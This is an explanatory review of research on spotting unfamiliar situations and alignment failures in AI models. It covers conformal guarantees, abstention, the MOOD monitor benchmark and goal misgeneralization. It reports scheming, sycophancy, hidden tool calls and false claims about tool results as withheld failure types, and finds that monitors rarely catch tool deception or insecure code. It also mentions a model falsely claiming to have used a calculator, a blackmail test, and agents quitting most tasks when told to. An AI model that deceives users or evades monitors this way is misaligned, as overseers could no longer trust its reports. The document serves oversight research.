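When the questions change, an overseer can give more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones. These weights are based on density ratios, which are hard to estimate for text. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then use a classifier to estimate the ratios from these numbers.

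For a very unfamiliar question, ordinary weighted conformal prediction returns every answer, which Lin and colleagues consider valid but useless. They replace the new question's weight with a constant $\lambda$, by default the largest weight of any calibration question. Calibration question $i$ then has the share

$$\pi_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j+\lambda}$$

of the total weight, and every question in the new batch gets the same threshold.

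The experiment used 16 open models and 17 MMLU subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. Each question had six options, and the target coverage was 90%. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. Weighting raised every model's median coverage and made severe shortfalls rarer, but it also made the prediction sets modestly larger.

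The gains were greatest where ordinary coverage was lowest. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method responds to the shift instead of enlarging every set. But enlarging every set would produce the same pattern, since the pairs with the lowest coverage have the most room to improve. A comparison with ordinary conformal prediction, with its coverage target raised until its sets match the method's in average size, would distinguish between the two explanations.

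The guarantee allows inaccurate weights, as long as $\lambda$ is at least as large as every calibration weight and the weights are computed without the new questions' answers. Coverage then falls short of the target by at most the average of $\sum_i \pi_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is a distance like the one in Barber and colleagues' bound. Bad weights therefore weaken the guarantee by an unknown amount. Lin and colleagues also show that the shortfall is small if questions close in meaning have similar scores in both subjects, a condition that a changed refund policy would violate.

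The default $\lambda$ also removes a warning that a new subject is unlike the old one. Suppose the two differ so much that every calibration question gets a weight of 0.001. The default $\lambda$ is then 0.001 too, so the shares are the same as if every weight were 1, and the method returns the same sets as ordinary conformal prediction. Lin and colleagues write that uniformly low weights make their method more cautious, but with the default $\lambda$ they don't. The method does become cautious when a few calibration questions have most of the weight, and if the effective sample size is below nine, every set includes all the answers. An overseer could recover the warning by checking whether the average weight is close to 1.

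### Promising both accuracy and answers

A system that abstains on everything makes no errors, so a company will usually also want it to answer some minimum share of questions. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies procedures that either certify both the error rate and the share answered for a new mix of inputs, or refuse to certify. The procedures use labelled cases from the old mix and unlabelled inputs from the new one, assuming covariate shift.

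They prove that if the density ratios are unknown, no procedure can certify every situation in which both promises could be kept, even with unlimited data. They set both the error limit and the minimum share at 50%, and consider procedures that issue a false certificate at most one time in eight. For any such procedure and any sample size, there is a situation in which a suitable threshold exists but the procedure refuses at least half the time. This is true even if no input is more than twice as common in use as in calibration.

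A simplified version of the proof uses many pairs of question types. In each pair, the two types are equally common in calibration, and the model gets 25% of one type wrong and 75% of the other. In use, one type is three times as common as its partner. If the more common type is always the easier one, the error rate is 37.5%, and if it is always the harder one, the rate is 62.5%. The labelled cases show which type is harder and the unlabelled inputs show which is more common, so a pair is informative only if it appears in both samples. With enough pairs, hardly any appear in both, and the two situations look the same.

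Known density ratios remove this difficulty. So does a list of groups, fixed in advance, within which the ratio is constant, because a procedure can then estimate one ratio per group. Liu and colleagues compared both versions with simpler methods on 1,024 synthetic cases, running each at least 1,000 times:

| Method | Cases in which it issued certificates | Cases with significantly too many false certificates |
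|---|---|---|
| Known density ratios | 583 | 0 |
| Ratios estimated by group | 8 | 0 |
| Error limit only, no minimum share | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates with no margin for error | 1,024 | 662 |

The first two methods issued no false certificates. The last three don't provide both guarantees, so their failures don't contradict their theory, but those failures show what happens when someone relies on these methods for this purpose.

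Estimating the ratios took a lot of data. In one setting, the version with known ratios began to certify with 4,096 cases and the version with estimated ratios with 524,288, though the two also differed in other ways. With about a million cases, the procedure certified less often as the number of groups grew, from always with four groups to 72% of the time with eight and never with 16.

Its guarantee also depends on the groups being right. In a further simulation, Liu and colleagues let the ratio vary within groups in a way linked to the model's errors. The procedure then issued false certificates, and nothing in its own calculations revealed the problem.

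Another experiment used a real change, from SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, to NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. To be certified, a model had to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The procedure certified neither Llama 3 8B nor DeepSeek-V4-Flash in any of the 1,000 runs with each. This was sensible, because the NewsQA answers later showed that, with errors limited to 10%, Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. The method with no margin for error certified Llama in 99.9% of runs, although about 28% of Llama's answers were wrong.

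### Abstaining under several kinds of shift

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. Their method combines several signs of uncertainty into a learned risk score. It tries thresholds for this score on calibration data, from strict to lenient, and keeps the last one before the error rate could plausibly exceed a set limit. They set the limit at 10% and ran 27 tests on each of two fine-tuned Qwen models, covering nine changed settings with three training runs each.

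| Rule for answering | 0.6B model: answered | Error rate | Tests over the limit | 4B model: answered | Error rate | Tests over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set contains one option | 54% | 24.5% | 14 | 74% | 12.1% | 9 |
| High top probability, certified threshold | 43% | 16.0% | 15 | 56% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned score from uncertainty alone, certified threshold | 38% | 6.4% | 5 | 56% | 4.8% | 3 |
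| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 33% | 5.2% | 4 | 60% | 6.2% | 6 |

The conformal sets did badly partly because their coverage guarantee doesn't apply to single-answer sets taken alone. The certified thresholds guarantee the right quantity, but only for data like the calibration data. Even on such data, they may fail 10% of the time, or in about three of 27 tests. The learned scores therefore did not do much worse under shift than their guarantee allows without shift.

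With an error limit of 5%, the full method answered none of the changed questions with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. It answered so few mainly because it had too little calibration data. Certifying a 5% limit with 90% confidence takes 45 answered calibration cases even if every answer is right, and many more if a few are wrong.

The most revealing test removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining answer was wrong. The full method abstained on only about 40% of these questions with either model, and the larger model's rate ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs. The method's detector of unfamiliar inputs flagged none of the questions because it used only the question text, which had not changed. Kadavath and colleagues' models had similar trouble identifying questions with no correct option.

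### Is a refusal a useful warning?

The methods that most often answered or certified broke their limits without any sign of trouble, while the more careful ones often refused. A refusal could serve as a flag, but in Liu and colleagues' synthetic cases the procedure with estimated ratios refused 1,016 of 1,024, and the version with known ratios certified at least 575 of those. As an alarm that the two promises can't be kept, refusal would have had perfect recall but a false positive rate of at least 98.6%, making it barely more informative than an alarm that always went off. The correct refusal on NewsQA is therefore weak evidence that the procedure can recognise a dangerous shift.

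Refusal is more useful for deciding whether a model can answer without review. A company could require a certificate first, and accept that it will often have to collect more data to get one. A refusal would also be more informative if the procedure had certified earlier batches of the same size, because a lack of data would then be a less likely explanation. But a refusal applies to a whole batch, so it can't identify which questions need human review. It also doesn't protect against changes that the procedure assumes won't happen, such as a change in the right answer to a question.

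A direct check for change can require fewer resources. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of options a model had recently chosen with the usual mix. When some topics became much more common than others, this test detected the change in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 inputs. Detectors based on confidence or on the meaning of the text detected it in at most 1%. The test comparing choices also gave false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, and the changes it detected had not reduced the models' overall accuracy.

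Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm helped only partly when the models gave wrong answers with high confidence. On MMLU questions, the share of streams with an error rate above 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

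## Experiments: detecting unfamiliar situations in which alignment fails

In the experiments so far, someone could mark each answer right or wrong. An overseer also has to notice when a model deceives, manipulates or helps cause harm in a situation that nobody prepared for. A separate monitor might give the warning, or the model itself might stop and ask for help.

### Withholding known failures

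A guard model may mislabel a kind of misconduct that its training did not cover. This is hard to test on commercial guard models, because their developers have already trained them on huge collections of known failures and would probably add any new one to the next version. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid this problem by training their own guard models on restricted data. Their benchmark, called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), withholds seven well-known kinds of failure:

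- jailbreaks;
- false claims about tools, such as telling a user that a failed tool call succeeded;
- tool calls that the assistant hides from the user;
- insecure code;
- scheming, where the assistant's reasoning reveals a hidden harmful aim;
- extreme sycophancy, where it flatters the user instead of being truthful;
- controlling behaviour, where it subtly steers the user into self-damaging choices.

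For scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour, the prompts resemble those in the training data and only the answers are unusual. For the other four, the prompts are unusual too.

The researchers made each guard model by fine-tuning a pre-trained language model on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The withheld failures are OOD for this fine-tuning but not for pre-training, which surely included insecure code and flattery. Feng and colleagues argue that this matches the real problem, since models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly in post-training. They also used a language model to search samples of the training data for the withheld failures. It flagged matches in at most 4% of conversations for six of the failure types and 7.8% for controlling behaviour, and the researchers attributed most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

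### Four detectors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how different a conversation is from the training data, whether or not the conversation looks unsafe. Feng and colleagues tested four ways to detect unfamiliar conversations.

The simplest method is an *ensemble* of five guard models, which uses the highest of their scores. If the models disagree about an unfamiliar conversation, at least one of them may flag it.

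*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a conversation of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(\text{token}_i\mid\text{earlier tokens})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers trained the predicting model only on safe conversations, so a high perplexity suggests that a conversation differs from its training data.

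*Mahalanobis distance* uses a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The researchers took the guard model's activations at the end of each safe training conversation and calculated their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. A new conversation with activations $h$ then has the distance

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

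This is ordinary distance rescaled by how much the activations usually vary in each direction. A deviation of 5 counts as 5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but as 0.5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 10.

The last detector is *a model's own rating of its certainty*. The researchers gave a set of written principles to a model trained to follow instructions, and prompted it to rate how certain it was about whether the conversation was aligned with those principles.

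The combined score of a detector and a guard model was the guard model's score plus a multiple of the detector's score. The multiple was the largest that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the withheld failures did not affect its value.

### What the monitors caught

The table shows recall for monitors based on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each threshold flags 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

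| Type of failure | Guard model | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both | Self-reported uncertainty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 32.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 21.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 2.9% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 11.1% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 4.6% |
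| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Average of the seven withheld types | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 7.1% |

The guard model caught about 31% of unsafe conversations of the withheld types, and adding both detectors raised this to 39%. The published averages are higher, at 38.8% and 45.7% respectively, because they also include the familiar unsafe conversations.

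Nearly all of that gain came from four types. On jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour, adding both detectors raised average recall from 54% to 68%. On insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception, it rose only from 1.1% to 1.2%. The monitors are set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, so on these three types they did about as well as picking conversations at random. No method in the experiment reached 20% recall on any of the three with this base model.

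The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its five members gave very similar scores. They were copies trained on the same data and had apparently learned the same mistakes.

Self-reported uncertainty scored only 10.3% on average in the published results. With other base models, its average ranged from 0% for three of them to 25% for the largest Qwen model. The method fails this way when a model gives extreme ratings to some harmless conversations, because keeping false alarms to 1% then requires an even more extreme threshold. The ratings still contained some information, since adding them to the guard model raised its average on the withheld types from 31% to 34%.

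### Why some failures looked ordinary

Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so it can miss a short lie. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens with an average log loss of 2, which is a perplexity of 7.4. If ten tokens contain a lie and have a log loss of 5, the perplexity rises only to 8.0. If flattery instead runs through half the tokens and raises their log loss to 3, the perplexity rises to 12.2. Feng and colleagues saw this pattern in individual tokens, with many surprising words in a sycophantic answer but few in a conversation with a false claim about a tool.

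For Mahalanobis distance, they plotted a larger guard model's activations in two dimensions. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay near this line, and the detector helped relatively little with them. Conversations with tool deception or insecure code lay farther away, and the detector raised recall on them by a larger factor. Recall started close to zero, though, and reached only 3.2% on insecure code, so a conversation can look unusual on such a plot and still fall below the detector's threshold.

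The researchers suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training. But the detector worked better with the guard model's activations than with those of the original pre-trained model. The published average was 44.8% with the guard model and at most 40.0% with the pre-trained one. Training to separate safe from unsafe conversations evidently preserved or sharpened some useful distinctions, though not enough to catch insecure code.

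An earlier experiment on a reward model found that slightly unfamiliar answers were the most misleading. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a small reward model that chooses the better of two summaries. On English text, it was right 72.3% of the time. Accuracy fell only to 70.3% when the text being summarized was translated into French, Spanish or German, but it fell to 65.7% when the summaries were translated. Calibration error rose from 14.5% to 20.0% when the summaries were translated, and fell to 10.8% when only the text being summarized was.

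They then replaced, inserted or deleted random words. With a few such changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the unaltered text. This improvement is weak reassurance, because when both summaries are random words, neither is better, and a model that gives each a 50% chance is calibrated. A detector based on the reward model's raw scores separated translated summaries from English ones with an AUROC of 0.73, and translated original texts from English ones with an AUROC of 0.63. MOOD uses newer models and more serious failures, but the monitors still do best when an input is obviously unfamiliar.

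### Bigger monitors and more varied training

Larger guard models usually caught more. These are averages over the seven withheld types, again with 1% false alarms:

| Base model | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |

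The smallest Qwen model with both detectors did slightly better than a guard model twenty times its size. Feng and colleagues expect the improvement with size to continue in larger models. However, the detectors hardly helped the 27B Gemma model, which is a reason for caution. Feng and colleagues suspect that its training settings were poor, because they used the same settings for every size. Without detectors, all six guard models had 0.0% recall on insecure code, the worst failure, regardless of size.

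More varied training might work better than a detector. To test this, the researchers trained a guard model on the original data plus six of the seven withheld types and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each type. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall was 52%, compared with 39% for the detectors.

Some of that gain comes from similarity between types. For example, training a monitor on hidden tool calls also helps it detect false claims about tools. The researchers therefore also trained separate guard models, each with one added type, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six relevant models flagged it. If variety has a benefit of its own, a single model trained on all six types should do better than the six separate models combined.

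| Type withheld | Any of six separate models | One model trained on all six types |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 58% | 82% |
| Hidden tool calls | 24% | 41% |
| False claims about tools | 28% | 31% |
| Jailbreaks | 69% | 61% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 59% | 58% |
| Controlling behaviour | 91% | 89% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls, but insecure code stayed near zero in both columns. A developer could not have predicted from these results which new failure the extra variety would cover. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the single model, because six monitors that each flag 1% of harmless conversations could together flag up to 6%.

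### The cost of false alarms

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags unfamiliar conversations whether or not they are harmful. To measure this, Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data they used to calculate the distance. False alarms on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed the same. A developer could repeat this whenever something new but harmless set off the alarm, but someone would first have to establish that it was harmless. MOOD contains no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so it can't show whether adding the harmless ones makes the monitor miss harm in that language.

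Even familiar traffic produces many false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are bad in ways that the monitor's training did not cover. With 39% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the monitor would flag 39 of them along with about 10,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers would read about 256 harmless conversations for every bad one, and at two minutes each, reviewing all the flagged conversations would take more than 330 hours.

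The guard model alone would catch 31 of the 100 with about the same number of false alarms, so the detectors would catch eight more. But if 1% of the harmless conversations were in a new language and the monitor flagged 98% of those, false alarms would roughly double to 20,000.

The false positive rate would have to be about 0.004% for half the flags to be useful. Setting such a threshold with a conformal alarm requires more than 25,000 harmless calibration conversations, but MOOD's familiar harmless test set has only 2,160. Lowering the false positive rate also reduced the detectors' advantage, which fell in the published average from at least 6 percentage points at a 1% rate to about 2 at 0.5%.

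A company could send flagged conversations to a slower and more capable monitor before a person reads them. People would have less to read, but the additional monitor might misjudge the same unfamiliar cases.

### The coin and the wall

The situations in MOOD differ from training in language, format or tone. A much smaller difference can cause goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues a wrong goal.

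*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles and enemies. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but usually ran past the coin to the wall.

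Rewards in training did not distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, because reaching the wall and reaching the coin always happened together. A maze game had the same ambiguity without any fixed location. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a mistake only if its designers cared about the shape rather than the colour.

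Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in new levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average score can leave a wrong goal in place if training is only approximately optimal. Training to minimise the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible score avoids this, because one kind of level where the wrong goal and the intended one require different behaviour is enough to produce a large shortfall. Existing methods based on this idea did better in simple grid worlds but did not always find the intended solution.

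All these remedies need some training levels in which the coin and the wall are apart. A developer who had not thought of moving the coin would not have known to include such levels. Language models also go through several kinds of reinforcement learning one after another, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that little is known about how such sequences shape behaviour in new settings.

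### Asking too late

If the agent can't tell which goal is right, it could ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave the CoinRun agent a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. At each step, a fixed rule determined whether to use the agent's own action or the mentor's. They tried five rules based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action, and set the thresholds from its behaviour in training.

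The agent got the coin more often with help than without it. But it asked mostly after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall, where the level did not end as usual. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level, though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. Asking at the wall would be too late for an agent whose mistake did irreversible harm.

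Trinh and colleagues also tried the detector Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. One version received the screen image, and another received the agent's internal representation of it. Both did better than the rules based on uncertainty, though the version given the screen image did so only slightly. Neither did better than asking the mentor for help at random moments. Random requests probably helped because more of them came early in the level, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

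To find out how much better a rule could be, the researchers trained two rules directly on the levels with moved coins. An overseer couldn't do this in practice, because it wouldn't have the new situation in advance. The rule that received the screen image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when a coin was visible and never when no coin was visible. The rule that received the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps with a visible coin and 13.4% of steps without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay and the agent often jumped over them.

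They conclude that the agent's internal representation apparently did not include the coin. Every coin in training was beside the wall, so the agent could earn its reward by running right. The evidence is indirect, because asking for help near ledges worked so well that the rule for when to ask may not have needed to detect the coin. But a representation without the coin would explain why the agent's uncertainty did not rise when it reached a coin.

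A detector that reads a model's internal representation has the same limit whatever its design. Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation of situation $x$, and let the detector's score $s$ depend only on $\phi(x)$. If two situations $x$ and $x'$ have the same representation, then

$$s(\phi(x))=s(\phi(x')),$$

so the detector must flag both or neither. More calibration data can't change this. The image classifier that could not distinguish dogs from cats had nearly the same problem. A separate monitor that receives the original input can avoid it, but only if the monitor's own representation keeps the difference.

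Plaut describes a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the mentor, once asked for help, kept control until the end of the level. Ensembles and Deep SVDD still did no better than deciding at random at the start of the level whether to ask. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer a level went on, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut points out that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm. Waiting to see whether a task is taking too long would be a poor safeguard for an agent pursuing a harmful goal.

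The problem also occurs outside CoinRun. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 rules for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, using 19 environments. No rule was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible rule. They had more success in choosing among rules before use. They trained a deliberately weak copy of the agent, had the full agent act as the expert, and kept the rule with which the pair did best on the training tasks. This imitates unfamiliar situations, where the full agent will be the weak one, but it requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do there.

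### What a guarantee would require

Asking for help can work in theory even when a single mistake is irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a series of situations and can ask a mentor what to do. Each step's score is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities close to the mentor's. It never observes the scores, so it can learn only from the mentor.

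The theorem also assumes *local generalization*, which gives the agent a reason to apply advice to new situations. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action from a situation at distance $d$ adds at most $Ld$ to the probability of catastrophe, for some constant $L$.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the mentor knows which. The other carries a small risk that is zero at the edges of the section, so advice about one section says nothing about the next. With $L=1$, a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is

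$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}=e^{-11.25},$$

or about 1 in 77,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks in a vanishing share of steps will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help occasionally at random, and also whenever it is about to take an action and the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. The learning keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small. As the number of steps $T$ grows, the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps that need help both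 fall to zero.

The number of requests for help grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this allows requests in 10% of a million steps when $n=1$, 72% when $n=10$ and 97% when $n=100$. These are upper limits, and an easier problem could need fewer requests. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. It proves that an agent in a setting where errors are irreversible can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less often.

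The theorem requires a measure of similarity that captures the important differences between situations. The CoinRun agent had no such measure. If its representation of a level is the same whether the coin is in the middle or at the end, the distance between the two cases is zero, and the algorithm will not query the mentor. The theorem also requires the mentor's answer to a given input to stay the same, so it would not cover the shop's new refund policy unless the policy were part of the input.

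### Telling agents to quit

Language models can follow an instruction to stop, which makes caution easier to test in them than in a game-playing agent. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The user's instructions were well meant but left out something important. In one task, the user asks the agent to give delivery access to Alice Smith, but it is unclear which person that is. Another language model rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

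The researchers compared three prompts. One did not mention quitting, another allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Allowing agents to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The requirement raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

| Model | Safety, quitting not mentioned | Safety, may quit | Safety, must quit if unsure | Tasks quit under "must" | Helpfulness, not mentioned → "must" |
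|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 35% | 1.05 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The results varied widely between models. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 and the six others only 0.15. GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its helpfulness, while Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of the tasks and lost almost no helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues take this to mean that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly.

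So several models could recognise risky or ambiguous instructions but usually carried on unless the prompt required them to stop. The loss from requiring this could be much larger than 0.03 in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that were all likely to go wrong. An agent that quit 72% of routine tasks would be useless, and the experiment didn't measure how often agents would quit routine tasks. It also tested ambiguity and danger rather than unfamiliarity, and a bank transfer with a missing detail may be a very familiar problem.

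Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably not cooperate by quitting or asking for help. He hopes to prevent this by training agents to be uncertain about their true objective, which would give them a reason to ask. The CoinRun experiment did not depend on the agent's cooperation, since a rule outside the agent decided when to call the mentor. The rule still failed because the agent was not uncertain.

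## Observations of finished models: internal signals, abstention and conduct

Researchers also study models after release. These studies can show whether a model has an internal signal of unfamiliarity, whether it acts on that signal, and how it has behaved in real situations. Researchers can also establish what caused a particular answer by altering the model's internal state. They usually can't establish which part of training produced the behaviour, because companies change the data, methods and model size all at once between releases.

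### Known names and unknown facts

The best-understood signal of this kind concerns names. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic broke down Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations into *features*, patterns that each tend to appear with a particular concept, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

When researchers gave the model a sentence to complete, without chat formatting, it wrote that Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about, plays pickleball. Asked about his sport in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default in chats and are strengthened by features for unfamiliar names. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for familiar names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers.

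To test this account, the researchers changed the features. Activating the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model express uncertainty. But activating the unknown-name features was apparently not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

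The same mechanism can produce invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-classification paper that he did not write. The features for familiar names were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. So the signal can show that the model recognises a name even when it lacks the requested fact. The coffee robot would have a similar problem if a familiar work surface switched off its caution about the vase.

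A signal can also come too late. In another prompt, the user hid a dangerous word in the initials of four harmless words. The model spelled the word out piece by piece, without representing it as a whole, and began to give instructions. Features for harmful requests became active once it had written out what it was explaining, but it refused only at the start of the next sentence. Asking it to avoid punctuation could delay the refusal further. The CoinRun agent also asked for help too late, after it had passed the coin.

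In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues had already found related signals using *sparse autoencoders*, networks that split activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components indicated whether a model recognised an athlete or a film. By changing these components, they could make the model refuse questions about things it knew or invent facts about things it didn't. They had trained the autoencoders on a base model, but the same components also affected refusals in the chat model. They infer that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

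This is the best evidence that post-training can use a signal of unfamiliarity rather than distort it. However, a signal that comes from pre-training probably indicates what was familiar in pre-training. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the blackmail test, the model had met similar scenarios in pre-training, through science fiction, but not in post-training, so such a signal would have given it no reason to stop.

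### Reporting an internal disturbance

Most people can use an internal signal only if the model reports it, and models sometimes make up what they report about themselves. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore tested reports that he could check, by changing the model's activations himself. The experiment had four steps:

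1. Record the model's activations when a user asks about a word, such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference represents the concept.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the difference to the activations in one layer while the model answers. In control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identifies the concept correctly.

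With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

In some failures, the injection affected the answer but the model did not report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

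In ordinary use, nobody would tell the model what kind of disturbance to expect. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said yes in 42% of cases with an injection and 20% of cases without one, which would be the recall and false positive rate for an overseer who treated every "yes" as a flag. Only two of the 50 answers with an injection gave any sign that the model had recognised the injected concept.

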